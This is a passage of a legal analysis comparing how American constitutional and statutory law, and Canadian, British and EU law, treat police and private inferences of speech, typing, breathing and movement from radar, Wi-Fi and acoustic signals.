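Kagan thought the number of users was a poor measure of whether someone had knowingly given up privacy. Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on, and had warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. She also raised questions that neither phone users nor police could answer in advance: what percentage of users would be enough, whether users would lose protection when a popular feature went out of fashion, what would happen if only one age group used it, and whether similar services from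 other companies should count.

On the government's theory in *Chatrie*, people lose protection when few others use a feature, because using it looks like a free choice. Under *Kyllo*'s qualification for technology in general public use, they may also lose protection when many others use a device. While few Comcast customers turn on motion sensing, a prosecutor who wants the records of those who do can argue that they volunteered them. Once most customers have turned it on, a prosecutor defending a scan from the street can argue that such sensing is in general public use. If a household can lose protection whether a technology is rare or common, the number of users is not a good measure of its privacy.

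Kagan relied on *Kyllo* for the aim of preserving the privacy that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, and for the rule that the amount of information does not matter. She did not discuss *Kyllo*'s qualification about technology in general public use. Her silence might suggest that the qualification is losing importance, but it is weak evidence, because ordinary people could not look up a stranger in Google's database and so the issue did not come up.

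### Gorsuch and Alito

Gorsuch would abandon *Katz*. He wrote that nobody knows whether the test concerns the expectations people have or the expectations they should have. In his view, judges are not equipped to find out what most Americans think, and it is not their job to enforce their own values. He would have ruled for Chatrie on the ground that the location data was Chatrie's property.

Surveys could partly answer the complaint that judges do not know what Americans think. The complaint about values is harder to answer, because any court that refuses to let protection shrink as technology advances is judging how much privacy people should have.

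Gorsuch also asked why following Chatrie digitally for two hours should be a search when an officer could have tailed him for as long. The majority's best answer is that no officer could have gone back in time to tail him, let alone everyone else near the credit union. That answer is weaker when an officer points a sensor at one house for one evening, so the homeowner would have to rely on the special protection of the home.

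In a part of his dissent that only Justice Thomas joined, Alito listed prevalence among the qualities of a technology that the Court had considered in earlier cases. The others were its capabilities, cost, conspicuousness, intrusiveness, precision, accuracy, security and comprehensiveness.

The list leaves open whether each quality strengthens or weakens privacy protection, and low cost can do either. In *Carpenter*, low cost favoured protection, because the expense of following people had once kept police from doing it often. Under the public-use test, low cost weakens protection, because cheap devices spread. If police used a cheap radar module, a defence lawyer could argue that cost no longer stops them from scanning every house, and a prosecutor could argue that anyone can buy the same module.

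### How far *Chatrie* reaches

*Chatrie* concerned phone-location records that a company held, not sound or radio signals that police had picked up themselves. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the ruling narrow and incremental. It points out that the Court still has not fully explained why location records get protection and bank records do not, and that the Court did not address whether police may buy similar data from brokers. Since July 2025, Google has stored Location History, the service at issue in the case, on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. NC Criminal Law predicts that the ruling will cover location records from other apps, such as Starbucks's.

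The sensing record most like Google's is an internet provider's motion log. If police asked Comcast for a week of motion events, they would get a retrospective record of activity inside a home. In *Chatrie*, Kagan objected to retrospective surveillance and cited *Karo* for the rule that finding out whether someone is at home is a search.

A prosecutor would reply that motion sensing is off by default and that Comcast discloses that it may give the data to police. But Google had also told users it could share their location with law enforcement, as Alito pointed out, and Chatrie still won. The government's stronger argument is that Kagan relied heavily on how indispensable smartphones are, and nobody needs a router that detects motion. A court could go either way, but it should give a lot of weight to the fact that the log describes the inside of a home.

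When an officer outside a house receives the signals directly, the household has not handed anything to a company, so the third-party doctrine should not apply. *Kyllo* and *Karo* remain the main cases. *Chatrie* mostly makes it harder to argue that a 30-second scan is too short to be a search.

The café typist has a weaker claim, because Kagan emphasised that phone records follow people into homes and doctors' offices, whereas a microphone on a café table records one person in one public place. But turning a minute of typing into an email is more like recording Katz's words than watching a car on a road. *Chatrie* suggests that a minute can be long enough, but it does not settle whether someone who types in public has exposed the words.

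### Do people have to shield themselves?

Some judges have held it against people that they did not hide what they were doing, as the appeals court did in *Kyllo*. The formula Kagan repeated in *Chatrie* also covers someone who "seeks to preserve something as private", and "seeks" could imply making an effort.

However, courts rarely rely on a person's own expectation of privacy when they apply the test. Kerr found that most opinions applying *Katz* in 2012 did not mention it.

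*Chatrie* further supports privacy claims by people who take no steps to protect their privacy. Chatrie could have turned off Location History, and Alito complained that the majority required a warrant regardless of "how feasibly users may opt out". Kagan wrote that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". If courts took the same view of routers, people would not have to give up Wi-Fi to keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements at home.

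A duty to shield would be fair only if shielding were easy and effective. A few defences come close, but they have limits. A password manager fills in a password without any keystrokes to record, but it does not protect a typed email. A curtain stops someone outside from reading the vibrations of a light bulb, but not from using radar. Noise suppression in meeting software can hide typing from other people on a call, but not from a phone on the same desk. Background noise can help, but it did not reliably protect a typist on a video call in Okada and colleagues' tests, and few people would want to work in it.

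Radio signals are harder to contain. A household could replace its Wi-Fi with cables, which would require some drilling and mean not using phones and tablets on the home network, but police radar would still detect the occupants. Metal lining in the walls would block the radar and probably most phone calls. Federal law prohibits jamming the signals by transmitting noise.

Manufacturers often control the most effective defences. Limiting how often apps can read a phone's motion sensor nearly defeated Ji and colleagues' eavesdropping, with almost no drawback for the user. Encrypting the feedback that devices send to routers would stop an outsider from reading it as LeakyBeam does, but this requires a change to the Wi-Fi standard, which a householder cannot make.

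A duty to shield would also bring back the circularity. Once most people used a defence, anyone who did not would seem to have accepted the risk, including people who had never heard of the technique. Privacy at home would depend on technical knowledge and money, and a tenant who is not allowed to drill into the walls would have less privacy than the landlord.

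## Which statutes apply when police or private parties infer speech and activity?

The Fourth Amendment binds only the government. People depend on statutes and tort law (which lets one person sue another for a wrong) for protection from private parties, such as a landlord with a radar, a neighbour who listens through the wall, an employer who decodes typing or a company whose routers detect movement. Legislatures wrote most of these statutes to protect messages, fingerprints or medical records, so using the same sensor can be illegal or unregulated depending on what its software extracts.

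### Words recovered from a crisp packet

The main federal statute is the Wiretap Act, which Congress passed in 1968, the year after *Katz*. Its central prohibition, in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), applies to "any person" who intentionally intercepts a wire, oral or electronic communication. Offenders face up to five years in prison, and victims can sue. Police can get a court order for an interception, but they must meet stricter requirements than for an ordinary search warrant.

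The reach of the prohibition depends on a few terms in the U.S. Code's *§ 2510. Definitions*:

- An *oral communication* is speech by someone who shows an expectation that nobody is intercepting it, "under circumstances justifying such expectation".
- A *wire communication* contains a human voice and travels at least partly by wire or cable, as a phone call does.
- An *electronic communication* is almost any other transfer of "signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence" by a wire, radio, electromagnetic or optical system that affects interstate or foreign commerce.
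- To *intercept* is to acquire a communication's *contents* with a device. Contents include "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of the communication.
- A *device* is anything that can do this, apart from some telephone equipment in ordinary use and hearing aids that restore no more than normal hearing.

Aiming a radar at a crisp packet to recover a conversation in a living room fits these definitions well. The people in the room are speaking, the radar is a device, and the transcript gives the contents of their speech. The Act applies even though the radar measures vibration rather than sound, because in 1986 Congress added the words "or other" to a definition that had covered only "aural" acquisition. A poor transcript is no defence either, because the Act also punishes anyone who "endeavors to intercept" a communication.

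According to the Justice Department's *Definitions—"Oral Communication"*, an expectation of privacy is normally justified in a home or office, but not in a jail cell or an open field. The statute therefore shares some of the uncertainty of *Katz*. If radar eavesdropping became common, a defendant could argue that the circumstances no longer justified the expectation. But the Act has no exception for devices in general public use, so police could not avoid the Act merely by showing that many people own the radar.

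The Act might not cover inferences that reveal only who spoke or that a conversation took place. Its definition of "contents" included both facts until Congress removed them in 1986. Wang and colleagues' radar system could assign utterances to seats without recovering any words. A landlord who used it only to learn that two people had talked in a tenant's bedroom until midnight would probably not be intercepting anything under the Act.

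Federal law also lets one participant record a conversation, or consent to someone else recording it, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or tort. About a dozen states, including California, generally require everyone's consent. A husband who leaves a sensor running while his wife talks to a friend cannot rely on either rule, because he is not part of that conversation.

### Typing gets much less protection

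The sound of typing is not an oral communication, because keystrokes are not uttered. It is not an electronic communication either, because it reaches the microphone as pressure waves in the air, and the definition requires transmission by a wire, radio, electromagnetic or optical system.

The typist's email becomes an electronic communication when it travels over a network, but by then the eavesdropper may already have the text. Courts generally hold that an interception must happen during transmission. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1994) applied that rule and found that seizing a computer that held unread private emails was not an interception.

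Larry Ropp was prosecuted for allegedly fitting a keystroke logger called a KeyKatcher to a colleague's office computer, where it recorded the electrical signals from the keyboard. In *U.S. v. Ropp*, Judge Feess (2004) dismissed the charge, although the government argued that the signals affected interstate commerce because the computer was logged on to the company's national network. Stanford CIS (2005), a law school centre, explains that the judge relied partly on an earlier ruling that limited the Act to signals sent through the modem and over a telephone or cable line.

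Kerr, in *Installing a Keylogger on a Personal Computer Does Not Violate the Wiretap Act*, thought the *Ropp* court's approach was wrong, and in 2005 a federal appeals court reversed another of the decisions the court relied on. Even if *Ropp* is wrong, the Act may not cover a microphone, because a microphone, unlike the KeyKatcher, does not capture a signal on a wire.

A typist's better argument is that many programs now send text to a server as the person types, so someone who decodes the key clicks at that moment acquires the contents of a transfer in progress. The Act does not expressly require the device to tap the wire. This argument seems untested and would not help someone who drafts a letter offline.

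A video call is a protected communication, but the Act lets participants record it, and Okada and colleagues recovered typing after joining calls as ordinary participants. A participant who recorded a call to steal a password would lose that exemption because the purpose is criminal, but one who was only curious about a colleague's notes might keep it.

The result is hard to defend as policy, because a man who dictates an email in his study has the protection of a federal criminal statute but may have none if he types it.

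The law has a similar gap for text recovered from a screen's radio emissions. *A review of TEMPEST Legal Issues*, an early paper on the subject, argues that the Wiretap Act does not cover these emissions because nobody intends them as communication.

A prosecutor could reply that the display cable carries a transfer of images, which the definition includes, but would then face the interstate-commerce objection from *Ropp*.

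### Breathing is not a message

The Wiretap Act protects only communications, unlike *Kyllo*, which protects any information about the inside of a home. When a police radar detects someone breathing, it picks up its own signal, reflected and slightly altered by the movement of the person's chest. The reflected signal carries information about the person, but the person has not sent anything to anyone, so there is no communication to intercept. The same radar could therefore violate the Act if its software outputs words, but not if it outputs a breathing rate.

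Wi-Fi feedback is a closer case because a phone does send it to the router by radio. The remaining question is whether an eavesdropper acquires the feedback's contents. In a 2014 case about web addresses, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read "contents" as the message a person intends to convey, not data about the message generated while sending it. On that reading, a list of angles is probably not contents, and the phone certainly wasn't reporting that someone was at home.

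A companion law, the Pen/Trap statute, covers what the Justice Department describes as addressing and other non-content information. It prohibits anyone from using a device to record "signaling information" without a court order, with exceptions, such as for service providers. Beamforming feedback might count as signaling information. If it does, a neighbour could not lawfully collect it, but police could get an order by certifying that it was relevant to an investigation, which is much easier than showing probable cause.

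### *Joffe v. Google* and what the public can receive

While photographing streets between 2007 and 2010, Google's cars also recorded traffic from unencrypted Wi-Fi networks in homes and businesses. They collected about 600 gigabytes of data, including emails and passwords, in more than 30 countries. Google apologised, and residents sued under the Wiretap Act.

The Act exempts electronic communications on a system configured so that they are "readily accessible to the general public". Under the Act, a "radio communication" is readily accessible unless it is encrypted or falls into one of four other categories, such as transmission over a common carrier's system. Google argued that anyone could lawfully listen because Wi-Fi uses radio waves and these networks were unencrypted.

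The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Joffe v. Google, Inc.* (2013). It held that a "radio communication", in ordinary usage, is a predominantly auditory broadcast, such as AM radio. It pointed out that on Google's reading, a sensitive email could lose protection because the doctor or lawyer who received it had not secured their network.

The plaintiffs still had to show that Wi-Fi data was not "readily accessible" in the ordinary sense. In September 2013 the judges held that it was not, because it rarely travels beyond 330 feet and most people lack the expertise to capture and decode it. They added in a footnote that keystrokes do not all become accessible to the public just because anyone can buy a keystroke logger online. Three months later they withdrew this part of the opinion and kept only the holding about radio communications, according to EPIC's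 *Ben Joffe v. Google*. Google (2014) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the Court declined.

In 2012, a federal judge in Illinois had reached the opposite result in a patent dispute. Techdirt's *Judge Says Sniffing Unencrypted WiFi Networks Is Not Wiretapping* quotes the judge's reasons: a suitable adapter cost $698, a basic one cost $198, and the analysis software was free. ITIF (2013), a technology think tank, similarly argued when urging the Ninth Circuit to rehear *Joffe* that televisions are sophisticated decoders too, yet nobody doubts that the public can receive an unencrypted broadcast.

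This is much like the disagreement over general public use, in which one side counts equipment and the other asks what people ordinarily do with it. Techdirt reports a third view, from Kerr, that the intent of whoever configured the network should decide. The statute's wording supports him, since it refers to how the system "is configured" and not to the cost of listening. On his reading, people would not lose protection when adapters got cheaper.

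Beamforming feedback would test that reading. A household that sets a Wi-Fi password plainly wants privacy, but its devices still send the feedback unencrypted because of how the Wi-Fi standard works. A court would have to decide whether to attribute the system's configuration to the household or to the standard.

Who has to prove accessibility also matters. Prosecutors charged Timothy Burke, a Florida journalist, with intercepting livestreams, including an unaired Fox News interview. In *United States v. Burke* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that prosecutors must plead and prove that an electronic communication was not readily accessible to the public. Otherwise, she reasoned, the government could charge someone for streaming a YouTube video and leave them to raise a defence at trial.

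The ACLU of Florida's *USA v. Burke* reports that the judge dismissed the wiretap counts and that the government appealed. In July, Burke's lawyers filed *Appellee's Response in Opposition to the Government's Motion for a Further Extension* (2026), which asks the appeals court to dismiss the appeal because the government had failed to pursue it. The judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but if they follow it, uncertainty about what the public can receive will favour defendants, including people who eavesdrop on Wi-Fi.

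### Gait and typing rhythm under state law

State privacy laws focus more on what data reveals about a person, and they differ sharply. Suppose a large café chain uses its smart speakers to recognise returning customers by how they walk, which Todt and colleagues' experiment suggests may be possible.

In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 would probably not apply. It requires companies to get written consent before they collect a biometric identifier, but defines that term as only a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. The definition does not include gait, typing rhythm or where a person sits, though a system that recognised people by voices recovered from vibration might create a voiceprint.

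Where the Illinois law applies, individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. An amendment in August 2024 limited each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. Legislators did not add gait or keystrokes to the law's list of identifiers.

The California Consumer Privacy Act defines biometric information much more broadly, expressly including "keystroke patterns or rhythms" and "gait patterns or rhythms" that contain identifying information. It also treats inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of someone. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that customers can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them internally or from public sources. The Act covers information linked to a person or a household, which should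 include a log of when a home is occupied.

California's consumer privacy law mostly gives people rights to find out what data businesses hold about them, delete it and limit its use. It does not generally require consent before collection, it covers only businesses above certain thresholds, and individuals can sue only over some data breaches. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require a risk assessment when a business uses automated processing to infer such things as an employee's performance, behaviour or movements from systematic observation, so an employer that decoded typing rhythms could need one.

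Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 comes closest to regulating inference. It covers health information that a company derives from non-health data "by any means, including algorithms or machine learning". Its definition of health data includes vital signs, so it should cover an identifiable customer's breathing rate. Its biometric provisions include gait and keystroke patterns. A company needs consent unless the data is necessary for something the customer requested. Consumers can sue, but the first private lawsuit under the Act, against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data from phone apps, so it may reveal little about how courts will treat sensing.

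The café chain would therefore need its customers' consent in Washington and have to notify them in California, while Illinois's biometric law would probably require neither. None of the three statutes would apply to a curious neighbour, because they regulate businesses and other organisations.

### Suing the neighbour

The usual claim against a neighbour or landlord is *intrusion upon seclusion*. Under the standard formulation, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person is liable if they intentionally intrude, "physically or otherwise", on someone's solitude or private affairs in a way that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. Its commentary gives the example of looking into upstairs windows with binoculars.

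This tort suits incidental signals in some ways. It requires no communication, so it can cover breathing and typing as well as speech. In *Hamberger v. Eastman* (1964), a New Hampshire landlord had hidden a listening device in a couple's bedroom, and the state's highest court let them sue without alleging that anyone had listened. By the same reasoning, a tenant might not have to show that the landlord had run the model on a recording.

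It is less certain that the intrusion would be highly offensive, as the tort of intrusion upon seclusion requires. A jury would probably condemn a man who tracked his neighbour's movements for a month, but might not object to a single reading that showed somebody was in. A Comcast customer whose router picks up movement in the next flat does not intend to intrude, at least until the customer notices and keeps watching. New York's courts do not recognise the tort.

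A California statute on invasion of privacy closely resembles the test in *Kyllo*. It lets people sue someone who uses a device to capture an image, sound recording or "other physical impression" of their private activity, if capturing it without the device would have required a trespass. The method must also be offensive to a reasonable person. The statute has no exception for devices in general public use, so a defendant could not avoid liability just by showing that the device is widely used. It is unclear whether a Wi-Fi measurement is a "physical impression."

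Most victims would never find out that they had any of these claims, because a passive receiver leaves no trace.

### When police buy or request the result

The Fourth Amendment generally does not apply when a private party searches on its own initiative and gives police the result, so police may not need to do their own sensing if a company has already done it. The amendment does apply if police direct the search. For example, an internet provider that turned on motion detection in a suspect's home at a detective's request would be acting for the government.

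In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court also held that police who receive the result of a private search may not go significantly beyond that search without separate justification. This limit could matter a great deal for raw data. Police who bought a company's log of motion events would learn only what the company already knew. If they bought Wi-Fi recordings that the company had never analysed and ran a model on them to detect breathing, they would arguably be going further than the company had.

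Another federal statute, the Stored Communications Act, generally bars an internet provider from giving the government records about a subscriber without legal process, the subscriber's consent or an emergency. Comcast might argue that customers consented through WiFi Motion's terms, but a clause about disclosure "without further notice" is weak evidence that they did.

The Stored Communications Act does not stop a provider from disclosing such records to private buyers, who may then sell them to police, though other laws may prohibit the disclosure. The Act may not cover a company that makes standalone sensors and provides no communications service. Government agencies have bought phone-location data from brokers on the theory that a purchase is not a search, and *Chatrie* did not address that theory. A record of someone's movements at home is just as revealing when the government buys it,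 but a court could still treat the sale as the company's own choice.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred agencies from buying many such records, but the Senate did not vote on it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases.

A specific statute can limit police access to electricity data. For years, Sacramento's public utility helped police search customers' meter data for homes that used enough power to suggest cannabis growing. California law prohibits utilities from disclosing such data, with narrow exceptions, and the utility relied on the exception for ongoing investigations. In late 2025 a state judge rejected that defence because police had asked for data on whole postcodes without evidence of any particular crime. The judge could apply the statute without deciding how common smart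 meters had become.

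## How do Canada, Britain and the European Union judge the same inference?

Judges and legislators in Canada, Britain and the European Union look mainly at what the sensing reveals. They do not ask whether the device is in general public use, as American courts do under *Kyllo*. This avoids arguments about sales figures, but the result then depends on how well a court understands the software that reads the signal.

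### A heat picture over Kingsville

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against "unreasonable search or seizure". As under *Katz*, police conduct a search if they intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *R. v. Tessling* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada applied that test to nearly the same facts as *Kyllo* and reached the opposite result.

In 1999 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police suspected Walter Tessling of growing marijuana at his home in Kingsville, Ontario. They had tips from two informants, but one was untested and the other did not directly implicate him. His electricity use looked normal, and officers watching the buildings saw nothing suspicious. On 29 April the police flew over the buildings with an infrared camera. They used the image and the tips to get a warrant, and found several guns and marijuana worth up to $22,500.

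In *R. v. Tessling* (2003), the Court of Appeal for Ontario set aside the convictions. Justice Rosalie Abella reasoned that police photographed the heat only to find out what was happening indoors. She wrote that their need to draw an inference "does not change the nature of what is taking place".

All seven Supreme Court judges who decided the appeal disagreed. Justice Ian Binnie wrote that the camera could not distinguish a sauna from a pottery kiln or a grower's lamp. It showed that something in the house gave off heat, but this, he wrote, revealed nothing intimate about Tessling and could never justify a warrant by itself. Binnie rejected Justice Scalia's view that every detail of a home is intimate, and he found the phrase "general public use" vague. He focused instead on the "nature and quality" of the information police could obtain about activities in the home.

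Binnie was equally clear that protection should not shrink as people get used to surveillance. He recalled Gordon Liddy, a Watergate conspirator who turned up his radio during private conversations because he feared hidden microphones. Someone with that fear no longer expects privacy, but Binnie thought they should not lose constitutional protection as a result. He wrote that an expectation of privacy is "a normative rather than a descriptive standard".

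Abella had worried about what thermal imaging might become, but Binnie wanted courts to judge a technology by its present capability and deal with improvements "step by step". If better cameras produced better information, that would be "a different case". The weakness of this approach is that police may use an improved device for years before a court considers it. In this case, more than five years passed between the flight and the ruling.

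### An 18-hour cycle in Calgary

Six years later, in *R. v. Gomboc (D.J.)* (2010), the Supreme Court of Canada split three ways over electricity data. Calgary police had noticed condensation on the windows of Daniel Gomboc's house and no snow on the roof. Without a warrant, they asked the electricity company to fit a digital recording ammeter, which logs the current flowing into a house over time. The current rose and fell in a cycle of about 18 hours, as it often does when lamps are used to grow marijuana. Police used the log to get a search warrant and found more than 165 kilograms of marijuana.

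Seven of the nine judges upheld the conviction, but for different reasons. The Court's headnote, reproduced in *Supreme Court considers privacy in electricity consumption* (2010), sets out the three positions. Four judges held that the log revealed only electricity consumption and that no evidence showed it exposed anything intimate. Three others, led by Abella, who had since joined the Court, thought the log permitted a strong inference about activity inside a home, which is presumptively private. They ruled against Gomboc because a provincial regulation let customers ask for confidentiality and he had not asked. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin and Justice Morris Fish dissented. They thought that a prediction about activity in a home conveys private information even if it is inconclusive, and that no ordinary customer would know about an obscure regulation.

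Five of the nine judges therefore accepted that inferences from electricity data can be private, although Gomboc lost. The other four relied on a gap in the evidence. George Hart had published his method for identifying appliances from a household's total consumption 18 years earlier, so the gap may reflect what the lawyers presented more than what such data could reveal. A test based on the quality of information requires expert witnesses, and a defendant who cannot afford an expert may lose a case that the science supports.

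### What an address leads to

In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada shifted the emphasis from what data shows alone to what it can reveal when combined with other data. Calgary police were investigating fraudulent online purchases from a liquor store. They asked Moneris, which processed the payments, for the buyer's IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Moneris gave them two. Police then got a court order for the names of the customers assigned those addresses, one of whom was Andrei Bykovets.

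The Court held, by five votes to four, that asking Moneris for an IP address was a search. The prosecution had argued that an IP address is a meaningless string of digits until a court order connects it to a name, but Justice Andromache Karakatsanis called it "the key to unlocking a user's Internet activity and, ultimately, their identity". Moneris had tied five transactions to the two addresses, and a list of purchases can reveal someone's habits before anyone knows their name. Companies such as Google can also match an address to their own records and identify the user without a court order.

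In reasoning that bears directly on sensing, the Supreme Court of Canada held that privacy protection depends on what the data tends to reveal, not on how police intend to use it. The court also noted that it had rejected the American third-party doctrine decades earlier, so people do not lose protection simply because a company holds their records.

Justice Suzanne Côté, dissenting, replied that on the evidence these addresses revealed only which internet provider the buyer used. According to *How private is an IP address* (2024), the dissenters compared an address to a fingerprint at a crime scene, from which police learn nothing until they match it with something else. That argument is good for an address that a buyer leaves behind in a fraudulent purchase, but weaker for a household whose router gives off signals all day, because police can collect those signals even if nobody there has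 done anything.

### Would Tessling win today?

Better software might not help Tessling's case on the original facts. If a sauna and a bank of lamps warm the same wall equally, they leave the same patch on a single thermal image, and no model can tell from it which one was the source. A series of images would also show how the heat changes over time. The cycle in *Gomboc* pointed to lamps because of its rhythm. A model might find a similar rhythm in a week of hourly images, and that would be Binnie's "different case".

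*Bykovets* may change the legal analysis more than the technology does. The police benefited in *Tessling* from the picture's dependence on other information, since it meant little without the informants' tips. But the majority in *Bykovets* counted what an IP address could reveal when combined with other information against the police. It cited *Tessling* without overruling it, so a court could follow either line. Taking one crude picture would probably still not be a search, but repeated scans that a model combines with other records probably would be. People have a still stronger claim to protection from a Wi-Fi system that detects breathing, because it reveals that someone is at home.

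The broader approach also helps when police record Wi-Fi traffic and analyse it years later, because having no plans for the recording when they made it would not excuse them. But the Court did not say whether "tends to reveal" includes what future models might extract. Taken far enough, the phrase could cover any trace, because almost anything reveals more when combined with other information. Karakatsanis answered that police can easily get a judge's authorisation when an address is linked to a crime. That is true when they are investigating a fraud with a known transaction, but less so when an officer has only a hunch about a house.

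### Britain's comparison with a bug in the room

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 covers sensing from outside a home. Covert surveillance of what happens in a home or private vehicle is *intrusive* if it involves a person or device inside. Under section 26(5), surveillance with a device outside also counts if the device "consistently provides information of the same quality and detail" as one inside might be expected to provide. Home Office guidance gives the example of a camera whose zoom lens regularly captures what someone could see from inside the house.

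The approval police need depends on whether the surveillance is classed as intrusive. They can use intrusive surveillance only to investigate serious crime, and except in urgent cases they need the approval of a chief constable and then an independent judicial commissioner. Other surveillance that is likely to obtain private information is usually *directed* surveillance, which a superintendent can authorise for ordinary crime without a judge's approval.

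Under this rule, protection increases as sensing improves, the reverse of what may happen under *Kyllo*. The sensor's price and popularity don't matter. But people get less protection from less accurate sensing, even when police act on the results. Even the best transcripts from Han and colleagues' radar had a third of the words wrong. A microphone hidden in the room would be far more accurate, so police could argue that the radar needed only a superintendent's signature, even though its transcript would be more likely to misquote the suspect.

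The Act also leaves open which indoor device to use for the comparison. LeakyBeam, the breathing detector, gives much less detail than a hidden camera but nearly the same information as a motion sensor on the bedroom wall. The zoom-lens example compares pictures with pictures, which suggests choosing an indoor device that collects the same kind of information. Even under that comparison, a prosecutor could argue that LeakyBeam did not work "consistently", because it missed the occupant in about one recording in six.

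British law exempts one old use of incidental signals. Television sets give off faint radio waves, and under section 26(6), using equipment from outside solely to detect a set is neither directed nor intrusive surveillance. Parliament could make an exception for detecting people who watch without a licence because it was writing a statute. A court applying a general test would have found that exception harder to justify.

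### The Convention's demand for a law

The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 states, including Britain and every member of the European Union, underlies the British Act. Article 8 protects private life, the home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with them only "in accordance with the law" and where necessary for a purpose such as preventing crime. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg therefore focuses less than American courts on whether police conducted a "search", and more on whether a clear law allowed and limited their actions.

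In *Khan v. the United Kingdom* (2000), police attached a listening device to a house in Sheffield and recorded Khan discussing heroin smuggling. The Strasbourg court found a violation of his right to privacy because only Home Office guidelines covered such devices. But it also held that using the recording had not made his trial unfair.

A law can permit surveillance without naming the technology. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted satellite tracking of a car under a German provision on "other special technical means" of surveillance. It reasoned that tracking a car revealed less than watching or listening to its driver. A government could try to argue that similar wording covers Wi-Fi sensing, but that reasoning would not apply well to a device that detects people in bed.

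The Convention deals more firmly with stored signals than American law does. The European Court of Human Rights' *Factsheet* (2011) summarises cases holding that a public authority interferes with private life merely by storing information about it, even if the authority never uses that information. A city-wide archive of household Wi-Fi recordings would therefore need a legal basis from the first day if a court accepted the raw signals as information about private life.

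Wrong inferences count too. When a French man who wanted to give blood refused to answer questions about his sex life, the blood service recorded him as barred from donating under a rule that applied only to men who had sex with men. The European Court of Human Rights objected that the entry rested on "mere speculation". The same objection would apply to a police file that recorded a model's guess as a fact.

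### When an inference is personal data

The European Union regulates the information itself through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, held in 2017 that this includes opinions and assessments, so an inference can be personal data even if the person never supplied it. A log of movement in a known flat would normally count as personal data.

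Under the GDPR, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including the technology available at the time. As identifying people from their gait becomes easier, the regulation should cover more Wi-Fi recordings that look anonymous. In September 2025, however, the Court of Justice confirmed that data without names can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people in it but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way to do so. Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a version of this rule to the definition of personal data. A company that buys unlabelled motion logs could argue that they are not personal data in its hands, at least until it acquires a model that can match them to people.

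The GDPR gives some inferences extra protection. Case C-184/20, decided by the EU's Court of Justice on 1 August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the director of a publicly funded body to declare private interests. An ethics commission published such declarations online, and they could include the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing a name that could reveal someone's sexual orientation through "comparison or deduction" was processing *special category* data, which the GDPR prohibits without a justification such as explicit consent. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

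Household sensors may record movement before dawn every day for one month of the year, which may suggest that a family is observing Ramadan, or repeated trips to the bathroom at night, which may suggest an illness. If every log that could support such a guess is special category data, almost all home sensing needs a special justification. Such a broad rule protects people well in theory, but it is hard to enforce evenly, and companies may respond by adding another consent box.

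The GDPR can also bind private individuals, whom American privacy statutes for businesses leave out. It exempts a "purely personal or household activity", but the Court of Justice read this narrowly in a 2014 case. It held that František Ryneš, a Czech man who had put a camera on his house after attacks on his family, could not rely on the exemption because the camera also filmed the street and the house opposite. The exemption should not protect someone who uses a router to track movement in the next flat either. Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the Union, and in 2021 a judge in Oxford ruled that a householder's security cameras had breached data protection law, partly because they picked up conversations well beyond his property.

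A separate directive governs police use of personal data. It requires a basis in national law and allows the use of special category data only where strictly necessary. It does not set a common warrant rule for sensing, so whether police need a warrant still varies between member states.

### The AI Act's list

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer workers' or students' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. It has also prohibited systems that use biometric data to categorise individuals by traits including religion and sexual orientation. Police may not identify people remotely in real time in publicly accessible places, subject to exceptions such as searching for a missing person. Stricter duties for other remote biometric identification were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December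 2027.

*Biometric data* here includes behavioural characteristics, such as the way a customer walks when it is used to identify them. The same is true in California but not under Illinois's biometric law. The Commission's guidelines also treat the way someone types as biometric, so an employer may not use typing rhythm to infer that a clerk is angry. Software that recovered the clerk's emails from the key clicks and inferred the clerk's mood from the words would fall outside this prohibition, even though reading the emails is surely worse. The GDPR would still apply.

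The list also fails to cover a breathing detector that reports only that someone is home, because the detector identifies no one and infers no emotion, and a house is not a publicly accessible place. A list gives companies clear notice of what they may not build, but its usefulness depends on how well its drafters guessed which inferences would matter.

### Sensing that leaves no trace

All these rules are hard to enforce against a passive receiver. Canadian defendants usually learn of a scan only if police use the result and have to disclose it. The GDPR gives people a right to ask what data an organisation holds about them, but they can use it only if they know which organisation to ask.

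European institutions handle secret state surveillance somewhat better. Since *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), people have sometimes been able to challenge a surveillance law at the European Court of Human Rights without proving that anyone used it on them. In Britain, inspectors check police records of covert surveillance, and a special tribunal can investigate a complaint from someone who only suspects surveillance. But the inspectors and the tribunal both depend on records, and an officer who decides that reading Wi-Fi signals needs no authorisation might not make a record.

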